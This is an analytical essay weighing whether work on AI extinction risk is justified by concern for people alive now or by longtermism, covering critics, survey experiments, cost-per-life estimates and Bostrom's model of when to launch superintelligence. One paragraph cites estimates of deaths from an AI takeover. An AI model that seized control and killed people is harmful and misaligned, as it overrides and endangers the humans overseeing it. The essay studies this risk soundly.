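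More recent critics concentrate on the steps between capable AI and extinction. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) re-examines the sequence behind both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which runs from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. Torres dismisses *AI 2027* as mostly science fiction, and points out that adding details to a story makes it sound more plausible but makes it less likely to be true. This is right about any single scenario, but the near-term argument requires only that all the ways AI might kill everyone have a combined probability of about one per cent.

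Critics also say that talk of extinction serves as advertising for AI companies, because an executive who warns that a product might end the world is also saying that it is powerful. Karpf borrowed the word "critihype" for criticism that accepts everything promoters claim about their technology. In May 2023 Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their stake in AI is a good reason to discount their warnings, whether or not they are longtermists, but it gives little reason to discount those of Yudkowsky, who wants to stop them.

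The most common complaint is that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Several AI researchers wrote in *Noema* that year that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and other researchers from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. They thought work on those problems would also help prevent longer-term disasters. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords gave policymakers a similar warning, but also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. The article adds that talk of existential risk in rich countries can attract investment to the digital economy while people in poorer countries bear the costs.

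The complaint combines a moral claim with an empirical one. The moral claim is that people alive now should not come second to people who may never exist, and it applies only to longtermists. Someone who makes the near-term argument has to compare deaths from a possible AI catastrophe with present harms to the same population, and the present harms may turn out to be greater. The empirical claim is that attention is limited and talk of extinction uses it up. Whether that is true does not depend on whether the speaker is a longtermist.

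### Testing the distraction claim

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk draws the public's attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

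Participants in the February study rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. Participants in the May study rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and those in the June study rated all three. Headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms compared with the control group; the changes would be negative if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

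| Rating of immediate harms | February or May study | June study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10 scale) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10 scale) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they adjusted their significance levels to allow for chance findings, and only the +0.18 was then clearly significant. The −0.42, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051), and the larger June study did not reproduce it. Judging by that study's p-value, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. The June participants also rated AI as both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

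In a University of Zurich announcement, Gilardi concluded that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the result and noted that Hoes had described worries about extinction as "sci-fi doom". Any bias she had was probably not in favour of people with such worries.

The experiments are good evidence against one version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. But the researchers in Noema were also worried about the effect on regulators and other researchers. A survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, but a legislative committee has limited time and a foundation has limited money, so whatever they devote to extinction can't go to problems like facial recognition. Greater public worry about AI might also lead legislators to spend more time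 on all its dangers. Ratings can't show which effect is larger. They also can't show the effect of years of coverage, since even the control group had been exposed to the headlines of 2023.

### A change of label

Torres distrusted new pitches before the 2022 dispute. In Current Affairs, they described an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who wanted the movement to take climate change more seriously, partly because dismissing it might alienate recruits. Torres thought a change of tone made for "marketing reasons" would mean little.

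The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement didn't mention future generations, but Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, argued that the statement concealed a longtermist worldview. Most people take "human extinction" to mean that our species dies out. According to Torres, longtermists and their allies care only whether we leave successors with the right qualities, such as consciousness, and many would be pleased if digital beings replaced us. Torres acknowledged that not everyone who signed shared these views, but said that at least 90% of the Center's funding came from people in the TESCREAL movements.

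Torres overstates this, because longtermists also think eight billion deaths would be terrible. But "extinction" is ambiguous in the way Torres describes, as the Effective Altruism Forum's 2025 debate on the subject showed. Speakers who mean that everyone now alive would die can avoid the ambiguity by saying so.

The charge of relabelling, like Lifland's argument from honesty, applies only to people whose real reason for working on AI risk is the far future, so it doesn't apply to Nanda.

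Crary writes that even without its stress on extinction, longtermism would be "a treacherous guide" to our responsibilities to later generations. In a note, she writes that MacAskill defends weak longtermism in his public writing and strong longtermism in his academic work, and that her argument applies to both versions.

Some critics are just as dismissive of people with no obvious connection to longtermism. When Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI, Bender and Hanna (2026) described it as the latest stop in his "descent into doomerism" in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. One of the panellists was Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Torres may be easier to persuade. Writing in Truthdig, they said that readers should of course care if AI might kill them and their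 families, and asked for evidence that it could.

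## Whether AI risk comes first if only living people count

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of humanity is worth about 7,000 lives. Saving that many people would cost about $30 million through charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for programmes that save the most lives per dollar. So a donor who cares only about living people should prefer AI work to malaria nets if spending $30 million on it lowers the risk by more than one in a million. Alexander thought it would lower the risk by much more than that, though he doubted that anyone could reliably calculate such small probabilities.

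Lifland was less sure. At Alexander's break-even price, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost $3 billion. Linchuan Zhang had recently suggested a fund that would aim to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for the same reduction. The top of that range is only three times better than break-even, which is well within the error of any such estimate. Lifland also thought tiny probabilities were unavoidable, because someone has to decide whether to fund a day's work by an average AI safety researcher, which presumably changes the risk by less than one in a million.

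### Lifland's comparison

In August 2022 Lifland compared AI work with the alternatives, giving future people no weight. It seemed suspicious to him that people who value future generations as much as the present one and people who don't value them at all would have the same top priority.

For AI he used Ord's 10% risk and an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed that the spending would have to last 30 years. The cost is then

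$100 million × 30 = $3 billion,

and the number of lives saved in expectation is

8 billion × 10% × 1% = 8 million,

or $375 a life. It wasn't clear whether 80,000 Hours meant a hundredth of the risk or a whole percentage point. Lifland chose a hundredth, which seemed more reasonable to him. The other reading would have made AI work ten times cheaper.

| Use of the money | Cost per life saved, or the equivalent |
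|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Biological risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

AI comes first in the table, but Lifland called the options approximately equal. He thought many of the estimates were so fragile that differences of 10 or even 100 times meant little. He concluded that making existential risk a strong priority may require caring about future people, and that otherwise the case for it depends on debatable claims about how much the work achieves and how much animals matter.

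The estimates in the middle rows are even less certain than the one for AI. A published estimate implied that preventing biological catastrophe costs about $104,000 per life saved. Lifland divided that by about 100 because the estimate had been described as conservative. He meant to assume that a given sum reduces nuclear risk by the same proportion as biological risk, but he divided the published cost for nuclear war by only 10. If he had divided by about 100 for both, preventing nuclear war would have cost about $120 per life saved, which is cheaper than his figure for AI.

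The animal figure depends on how a chicken's suffering compares with a human's. Lifland used an estimate that weighted animals by their number of neurons, and one reader thought this was about the most pessimistic plausible method. Another reader, who gives a chicken twice the moral weight of a human, had calculated that campaigns for better treatment of chickens do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities. Most people would reject that weight, but a less extreme one would still put animal welfare ahead of AI, because the gap in the table is only 20%.

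### A margin of twelve

AI work has a wider lead over global health. It falls behind only if it is less than a twelfth as effective as Lifland assumed, which could happen if the risk were below about 0.8% instead of 10%, or if $3 billion removed less than a twelfth of 1% of the risk. The lead would also disappear if the risk, the effect of the money and the number of deaths were each overestimated by a factor of 2.3.

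A factor of 12 counts for much less here than in a comparison of two malaria programmes, where it would be decisive. Here, one side of the comparison comes from years of research and the other from a few guesses. Zhang wrote that his figures came from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking and a few days of less clear thinking. He thought the main disagreement was over how much to penalise an estimate for lack of rigour. One reader pointed out that Zhang's target was a price people might be willing to pay, which doesn't show that any project is available at that price.

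People close to the largest funder were sceptical too. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, thought that the available projects would reduce AI risk substantially less than Lifland had assumed, and that donors might need to value future people for AI work to beat bednets. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, said that being merely 4 to 20 times better didn't seem like a clear-cut case.

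### Diminishing returns

Todd's main objection was that Lifland's calculation might describe the first donations better than additional ones. He guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective. But he expected donors and governments to spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades, and an additional donation would then do perhaps 10 to 100 times less good. If AI work became 10 times less effective, saving a life would cost $3,750, slightly less than it costs through global health work. If it became 100 times less effective, saving a life would cost $37,500.

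Todd had made a similar calculation for existential risk as a whole the year before. He found that cutting the risk by one percentage point would save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities if it cost less than $234 billion. He thought the first point might cost $10 billion, which would make it about 20 times better than those charities. The next might cost over $100 billion and be less than twice as good as the charities. He expected reducing existential risk to be a contender for the top priority even if only present lives count, but not a clear winner, and he thought it was probably wrong to tell people who care only about the present to donate to it.

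His best guess was that returns are logarithmic, meaning every doubling of spending reduces risk by the same amount. Going from $100 million to $200 million would then achieve as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, so an extra dollar would do a tenth as much good once total spending had grown tenfold.

Lifland wasn't convinced that this pattern fits AI. Researchers hadn't yet agreed on how to approach the problem, so there may have been no easy projects to use up. He was also unsure whether earlier efforts, apart from bringing people into the field, had done more good than harm.

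*What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that an AI safety career does as much good as donating a few million dollars a year, but warns that the result is very sensitive to unknown inputs. A commenter on the piece believed that much past safety research had been harmful, because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. If that is right, that kind of research doesn't belong on a list of ways to save lives.

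### Who is still alive when it happens

Lifland applied the risk over a whole century to the eight billion people alive at its start. One reader objected that most of them will die of other causes before the century ends, and that the survivors will be old. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore count fewer deaths, and fewer years lost per death.

If everyone alive today had about 32 years left and the risk were the same every year, only about a third of it would fall within their lifetimes, and this correction would raise Lifland's $375 to roughly $1,150. The correction is much smaller if most of the danger comes in the next 20 years.

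The same objection applies even more strongly to animal welfare. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so a campaign against cages mostly helps birds that haven't hatched when the donor pays for it. On a strict view that only existing beings count, those campaigns are worth almost nothing.

Other corrections make preventing catastrophes look better. Preparing for the worst pandemics also prevents deaths in ordinary ones. One reader noted that the vaccine technology this preparation would fund had helped against COVID-19, but was less confident that AI work has similar benefits.

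Living people could also gain far more than 32 years if safe AI led to cures for ageing. Another reader described a case in which nearly all the value at stake comes from the enormously long lives that people now alive might have after AI arrives. Counting those years would bring the huge numbers of the longtermist argument back into a calculation meant to avoid them. A reply pointed out that most people would refuse a gamble that gave them a one-in-a-million chance of living ten million times as long and otherwise killed them at once, so they don't value extra years in proportion to their number.

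### Lewis's estimate

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis estimated how bad extinction would be on a person-affecting view. He assumed a population of 7.6 billion with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, people would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total.

Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction, spread evenly over the century, and a programme costing $1 billion a year that would reduce that risk by a hundredth. His model gave a mean cost of $9,200 for each year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. That is much more than the best global health charities, which save a year of life for about $100, but less than extra spending on healthcare in rich countries. Lewis concluded that existential risk work was a good buy but probably not the best one, and added that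 people should be suspicious of an analysis that ranked it best.

At 32.5 years per life, $9,200 per year of life is about $300,000 per life, or 800 times Lifland's figure for AI. Both men left out future people, so none of the gap comes from ethics. Lewis used a risk of 1%, while Lifland used 10%. Lewis also assumed that removing a hundredth of the risk would take $100 billion over the century, while Lifland assumed $3 billion. Together, these differences account for a factor of about 330. Most of the rest arises because Lewis used ranges instead of single values, and the cases where the money achieves little raise the average cost.

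Lewis considered his assumptions conservative, and the replies show how much the result depended on them. One reader assumed a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion would lower it to 9.9%. This gives a cost of $125 per life saved, although the reader was probably not quite that optimistic. Another had worked on a model at the Centre for Effective Altruism that put the cost of a year of healthy life at about £2, but now thought the true figure was at least 10 to 100 times higher.

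### Alexander's reply

Alexander wasn't sure what question Lifland's table answered. He wrote that most people would not consult a cost-effectiveness estimate before choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. The effective altruism movement didn't follow such estimates either, since it spent more on global health than on animal welfare and AI risk combined. A perfect philosopher would have to settle many other questions before reaching longtermism. For instance, human extinction might end the suffering of farm animals, which could even make the estimated value of preventing extinction negative.

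He also asked whether the ranking meant that donors should put all their money into AI, or do so only until the best projects ran out. He suspected that they already had run out, because long-term funds had trouble finding things to pay for. One commenter answered that the practical question was how Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, should spend his billions.

Lifland conceded most of this. He agreed that the numbers were no reason to put everything into AI, and that an ordinary listener wouldn't think this way. But he thought people deciding whether to spend their careers on existential risk should care about the comparison. He added that if a dozen awkward questions could each reverse a ranking that counted only living people, that was a reason to mention the long-term future, which might outweigh them all.

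Alexander is right about most listeners, and his reply is a good defence of leading with the danger, but it doesn't show that AI risk comes first. Someone terrified of AI can still save more people by buying malaria nets, just as someone afraid of flying may do more for their own safety by quitting smoking.

Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours wrote that he would probably not be working on existential risk if he knew that only about ten times as many beings would ever live as were alive then. He found global poverty and animal welfare more motivating, so he needed a very strong case to work on anything else. Nanda had reached the opposite conclusion about existential risk work.

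### The sum with figures from 2025 and 2026

Most of Lifland's inputs now have newer versions. For the risk, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts from May and June. The experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The figures for 2100 are 2% and 10%, but 2050 is more suitable here because far more of today's population will still be alive then.

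Some of these catastrophes would leave survivors. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by AI systems would kill about half of living people in expectation and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. Assuming that half of people die, and changing nothing else, would double Lifland's $375 to $750. But half may be too low for the experts' question, which leaves out takeovers that kill few people.

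Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main philanthropic funders of AI safety give. The entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting, and they leave out spending by AI companies and governments. For comparison, GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 to $5,500 for grants made between 2022 and 2024.

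| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People alive | 8 billion | Rounded, as in Lifland's sum |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% (slow progress) or 5% (rapid) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Share of people killed | 50% | Redwood Research |
| Philanthropic spending in 2026 | $1.85 billion | Manifund |
| Cost of saving a life through global health | $4,500 (middle of the range) | GiveWell |

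The result is only illustrative. At $4,500 a life, $1.85 billion would save about 411,000 people. To match that, a year of AI safety funding has to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills four billion people by

411,000 ÷ 4 billion ≈ 0.01 percentage points.

The funding has to cut the risk by the same number of percentage points whether the risk is 1% or 5%, but that cut is more plausible at 5% because it is a smaller share of the risk. With rapid progress (5% risk), the funding has to prevent about one in 490 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, compared with about one in 100 with slow progress (1% risk).

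Nobody has measured whether AI risk comes first if only living people count. The best substitute is still the old guess that spending $3 billion removes 1% of the risk. The table gives the cost per life saved under that guess, and again if the money now achieves a tenth as much. The last column assumes a 20% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050, which is higher than the median expert's estimate.

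| Share of the risk that $3 billion removes | Slow progress | Rapid progress | 20% chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7,500 | $1,500 | $190 |
| 0.1% | $75,000 | $15,000 | $1,900 |

The lower row is probably more accurate for a new donation. Todd estimated in 2021 that annual spending on the top priorities for reducing existential risk, including those outside AI, was less than $300 million. Philanthropists alone now expect to spend over six times as much on AI safety, so if returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar would do less than a sixth as much good as in 2021. But researchers may now have better problems to work on because AI systems are more capable.

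On the experts' figures, AI work beats global health only if progress is rapid and returns have fallen very little. Rapid progress means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Even then, a threefold fall in returns would cancel the advantage. For someone with the views in the last column, AI work would still beat global health after a 20-fold fall. The near-term argument can put AI first for people who think they will probably soon see a moment that decides whether a catastrophe happens, and who rate the danger well above what the median expert does. Others will need some concern for future generations to put AI first.

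The standard for comparison may also be too strict. Coefficient Giving estimates in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) that the more than $1 billion it had previously committed to GiveWell's recommendations saved over 100,000 lives, or very roughly $10,000 each. The government's standard, which values a life at $10 million, is too lenient. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* pointed out that this is about 2,000 times what the best charities spend to save a life.

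Donors' priorities have changed a good deal since Alexander described them. GiveWell (2026) approved $418 million in grants in its 2025 year, less than the $566 million the listed funders gave to AI safety. For 2026, Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations and about $1 billion for catastrophic risks.

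## Whether the two reasons support the same AI policy

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander expected longtermists and people who count only the near future to disagree about what to ask of companies and governments "pretty rarely, in ways that rarely affect real practice". MacAskill replied that any such agreement was very fragile and could change as more money arrived or the evidence shifted.

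Alexander was mostly thinking of grants for things like safety research and pandemic preparation, which both groups want. He did not discuss how fast companies should build advanced AI, which is where the two reasons can differ most.

### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom's reason for putting safety before speed in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) was that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth

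1% × 1 billion years = 10 million years.

In "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a longtermist should accept a century's delay to lower the risk by one in ten million.

Bostrom then considered what someone should do if they don't count the loss of people who would never be born. If none of the six billion people alive at the time would benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He thought this was comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't outweigh everything else.

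But he also thought it overconfident to put the chance of a life-extension breakthrough within our lifetimes below about 1%. People who lived to see one might enjoy billions of years of subjective experience. Extinction would destroy that prospect, and so would dying of old age before the breakthrough. Someone who counts only existing people therefore has to balance the two dangers, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

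### The 97% result

Bostrom worked out that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counting only people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

His first calculation compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.07% a year, and if medicine developed by superintelligence kept everyone at that rate, they could expect to live another 1,400 years or so. Suppose the launch kills everyone immediately with probability *x*. It raises life expectancy if

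(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If AI raises life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to cure, the limit is

1 − 40/60 ≈ 33%.

Better lives raise both limits. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, they become 98.6% and 66.7%.

Bostrom told a critic that it would be highly misleading to conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation shows only that people would live longer on average. It also leaves out waiting until AI is safer, which is the option most people who want to slow AI down have in mind.

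### How long to wait

During a delay, researchers can make AI safer, but people keep dying. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% die each year. Suppose launching today has a 20% risk of killing everyone, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But the 2.5% who die that year lose an 80% chance of a very long life, also a loss of about 2 points. The gain and loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months.

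Bostrom's formula amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. Someone who starts below 19% should launch at once, and someone who starts at 50% or 80% should wait until the risk has come down to 19%.

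The table shows the best delay for other rates of progress.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

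The longest delays are justified when research progresses at a moderate or slow pace. If progress is fast, most of the danger is soon gone, and if there is hardly any progress, lives are lost during the wait for almost no benefit.

Bostrom then varied what people value, and the best delay changed by years instead of months. Discounting future years at 3% makes the extra centuries less attractive, which favours caution. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. With a risk of 80% and progress of 1% a year, it rises from 14 years to 76, by which time most people now alive would be dead. If life after the launch is also twice as good, people have more reason to hurry, and the best delay in the first case falls from 2.6 years to zero.

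Most people would also refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. When Bostrom added this aversion to risk, the delay went back up to 1.1 years. Even then, people would launch with about an 18% chance of killing everyone.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research will probably progress at an uneven rate. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. They would solve the easiest problems first, and progress would then slow.

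In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until it arrives. Progress then jumps to 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, before dropping back to 5%. Those 16 months of work with the real system roughly halve the risk. If the initial risk is 20% and people can choose when to build AGI and when to use it widely, the best plan for those now alive is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before wide use. They would launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise, at a risk of about 10%.

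Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down once they have it. He also recommends basing the length of the pause on safety test results. In his calculations, launching after good results and waiting after bad ones did better than fixing the length in advance.

A longtermist could agree that a late pause gains the most safety per year, but would see much less reason to skip the five years of research before it. They would rather have both those years and a long pause.

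Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody fully controls the date and a badly designed pause could make things worse. Development might move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be dangerously sudden. Governments might also make a temporary ban permanent. He finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which a leading developer uses up its own lead on safety, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A longtermist has to take these practical objections as seriously as anyone else does, except that a long delay does much less harm on the longtermist view.

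### How far apart the delays are

The formula also gives a longtermist's answer if we change what counts as the cost of waiting. Ordinary deaths don't end humanity's future, so the main cost is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that makes this comparison. Suppose the other risks come to 0.1% a year, slightly more than Ord's estimates imply, and that a successful launch removes them. With safety progress of 10% a year, the longtermist should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to

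0.001 / (0.001 + 0.105) ≈ 0.9%,

whereas someone who counts only existing people, and expects them to live 1,400 years, would launch at 19%.

The table compares the best delays, again with progress of 10% a year. The middle row uses the smaller gain in life expectancy.

| Who counts | Initial risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, who would live 1,400 years | No delay | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
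| Existing people, who would live 60 years | No delay | No delay | 11 years | 20 years | 24 years |
| All future generations | 7 months | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years | 42 years |

The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how quickly research reduces the risk, but the differences between the rows are large enough to matter. With a 50% initial risk, about three in five people alive today would die of ordinary causes during the longtermist's 38-year wait. Some of them might have lived for centuries if the launch had come sooner and gone well.

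So Alexander's claim doesn't hold for the speed of AI development, at least among people who expect AI to cure ageing. It holds much better for safety research. Even someone who wants to launch superintelligence immediately would prefer a lower risk at launch. Nobody can launch it yet, so both groups have reason to fund safety research in the meantime.

The first columns are a problem for anyone who argues from a low probability of disaster. Nanda argued that a 1% chance of extinction was enough to justify working on AI risk. It may well be, but someone who counts only existing people and expects AI to give them even 20 more years of life would see no reason to delay it at that level of risk. At a 5% risk, that person and the longtermist disagree by 16 years about how long to delay.

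### What people want besides a long life

These delays follow from assuming that people care only about how long and how well existing people live. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. He thought the surgery analogy left out the patient's own wishes by treating the operation as something a social planner could schedule.

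Bostrom replied that the patient would still decide, and that an analysis of the trade-offs could inform the decision. The paper does discuss love for relatives. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for her sake, and Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. This covers only relatives who already exist. Bostrom acknowledged that a wish for humanity to continue belonged in a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write.

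A reader tested how much that wish matters by rerunning the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and could still expect to live about 1,000 years. The risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. The delay grew by at least four years in every case Bostrom considered in his basic timing model.

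Changing the launch by a few years hardly affects life expectancy when the launch is already near the date that maximizes it, so moderate concern for the future is enough to justify a much longer wait. This is probably the most useful result in the discussion, because few people are either strict longtermists or wholly indifferent to what happens after they die.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and called indifference to future people "deeply sociopathic". He argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a remote chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably be extinct by now if they had. The calculation doesn't quite imply this, because with 1,400 years at stake, the gamble raises life expectancy only if it has at least about a 3% chance of success, and no earlier generation had odds like that. But the required chance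 shrinks as the promised lifespan grows, so Habryka's objection is stronger against anyone who counts a million years of life without discounting them.

Bostrom answered that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". He thought it might form part of a more plausible view, or hold some of the votes in a "moral parliament", where delegates representing a person's different ethical views negotiate. He added that governments behave more as if they valued their existing citizens than as if they valued all possible people equally. They spend far less on nuclear waste than on amenities for the current population, and they leave their successors large debts.

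Habryka accepted that governments don't weigh future people equally, but said this was very different from not minding extinction. He thought almost any politician would be horrified to hear that everyone had become infertile, even if those already alive went on to live happily. He seems right, because someone who cares less about future people can still care a good deal about whether there are any.

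### Consent and a "deniability clause"

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström was less willing to treat Bostrom's paper as one part of a larger analysis. He called its statement that it considers only existing people "a kind of deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown conclusions that readers might act on. He also held Bostrom responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first, since AI might destroy everything before Bostrom published the other.

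The charge is partly unfair, because Bostrom states the restriction early in the paper and again at the start of his conclusion. But a policymaker could still read the surgery analogy on its own and never learn that it leaves out future generations.

Häggström also objected that the paper doesn't discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody builds superintelligence. He guessed that ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. People who are dying might answer differently, but people can reasonably refuse to let someone else risk their lives, even when the odds favour them.

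### Who would live longer

Averages also don't show how the gains differ between people. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best delay shorter.

That assumes that the worst off would receive the treatments. One reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live 1,400 years. Average life expectancy across eight billion people would then rise by less than five hours, and the launch would be worthwhile on average only if the risk of killing everyone were below about one in 80,000. The example is extreme, but it shows how much Bostrom's results depend on almost everyone benefiting. His paper doesn't address most questions about who would benefit.

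Another reader pointed out that death isn't the worst possibility. The people who control a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The 97% limit would be far too high if some of the successful launches led to lives worse than death.

Others thought that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would change the answer, and thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for AI if we became confident that research would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He thought that if people somehow became safe both individually and collectively, even someone who counts only the living should favour much slower AI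 development.

### Whether the near-term reason produces accelerationists

MacAskill predicted in 2022 that some people recruited with the near-term argument would come to want faster AI. Bostrom's 2026 paper shows that they could reach this conclusion without a logical error. The paper is poor evidence that they do, since Bostrom was a longtermist author long before he wrote it and doesn't accept its starting point as the whole of ethics.

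At least one of MacAskill's readers fits the prediction fairly well. This commenter gives substantial weight to existing people and thinks a pause would gravely harm billions of them by delaying medical progress. The commenter also admitted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, as MacAskill had expected. It is unclear whether the near-term argument had recruited this person, and one commenter is little evidence of how common the view is.

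Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, are a clear counterexample. Their position also fits the model, because if launching AI means almost certain death and waiting makes it no safer, even someone who counts only existing people should never launch it.

MacAskill's prediction is therefore most plausible for recruits who think the danger is small, expect AI to extend their lives greatly, and care little about what happens after they die. The near-term argument doesn't require the last two. A parent who works on AI risk because AI might kill their children is unlikely to decide that a 19% risk is low enough.

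### Other policies on which the reasons differ

Speed is the largest disagreement, but there are others. *A case against strong longtermism* lists several longtermist priorities besides preventing extinction, including avoiding stable totalitarianism and saving money to use later for the future's benefit. The table lists the main differences between counting only existing people, with lifespans like ours, and counting every generation.

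| Policy choice | Only existing people count | All future generations count |
|---|---|---|
| Making a disaster kill 99% of people instead of everyone | Saves one person in 100 | May save almost the whole future |
| Building refuges whose occupants could repopulate the world | Poor value, because few people fit inside | Possibly excellent value |
| Controlling AI for 80 years, with no plan for afterwards | Nearly as good as permanent control | Much less valuable than permanent control |
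| Preventing AI from locking in bad values after everyone now alive has died | No value | Could be as important as preventing extinction |
| Investing money to spend on risks in later centuries | No value | Worth considering |
| Preventing vast suffering in the distant future | No value | Could be the top priority |

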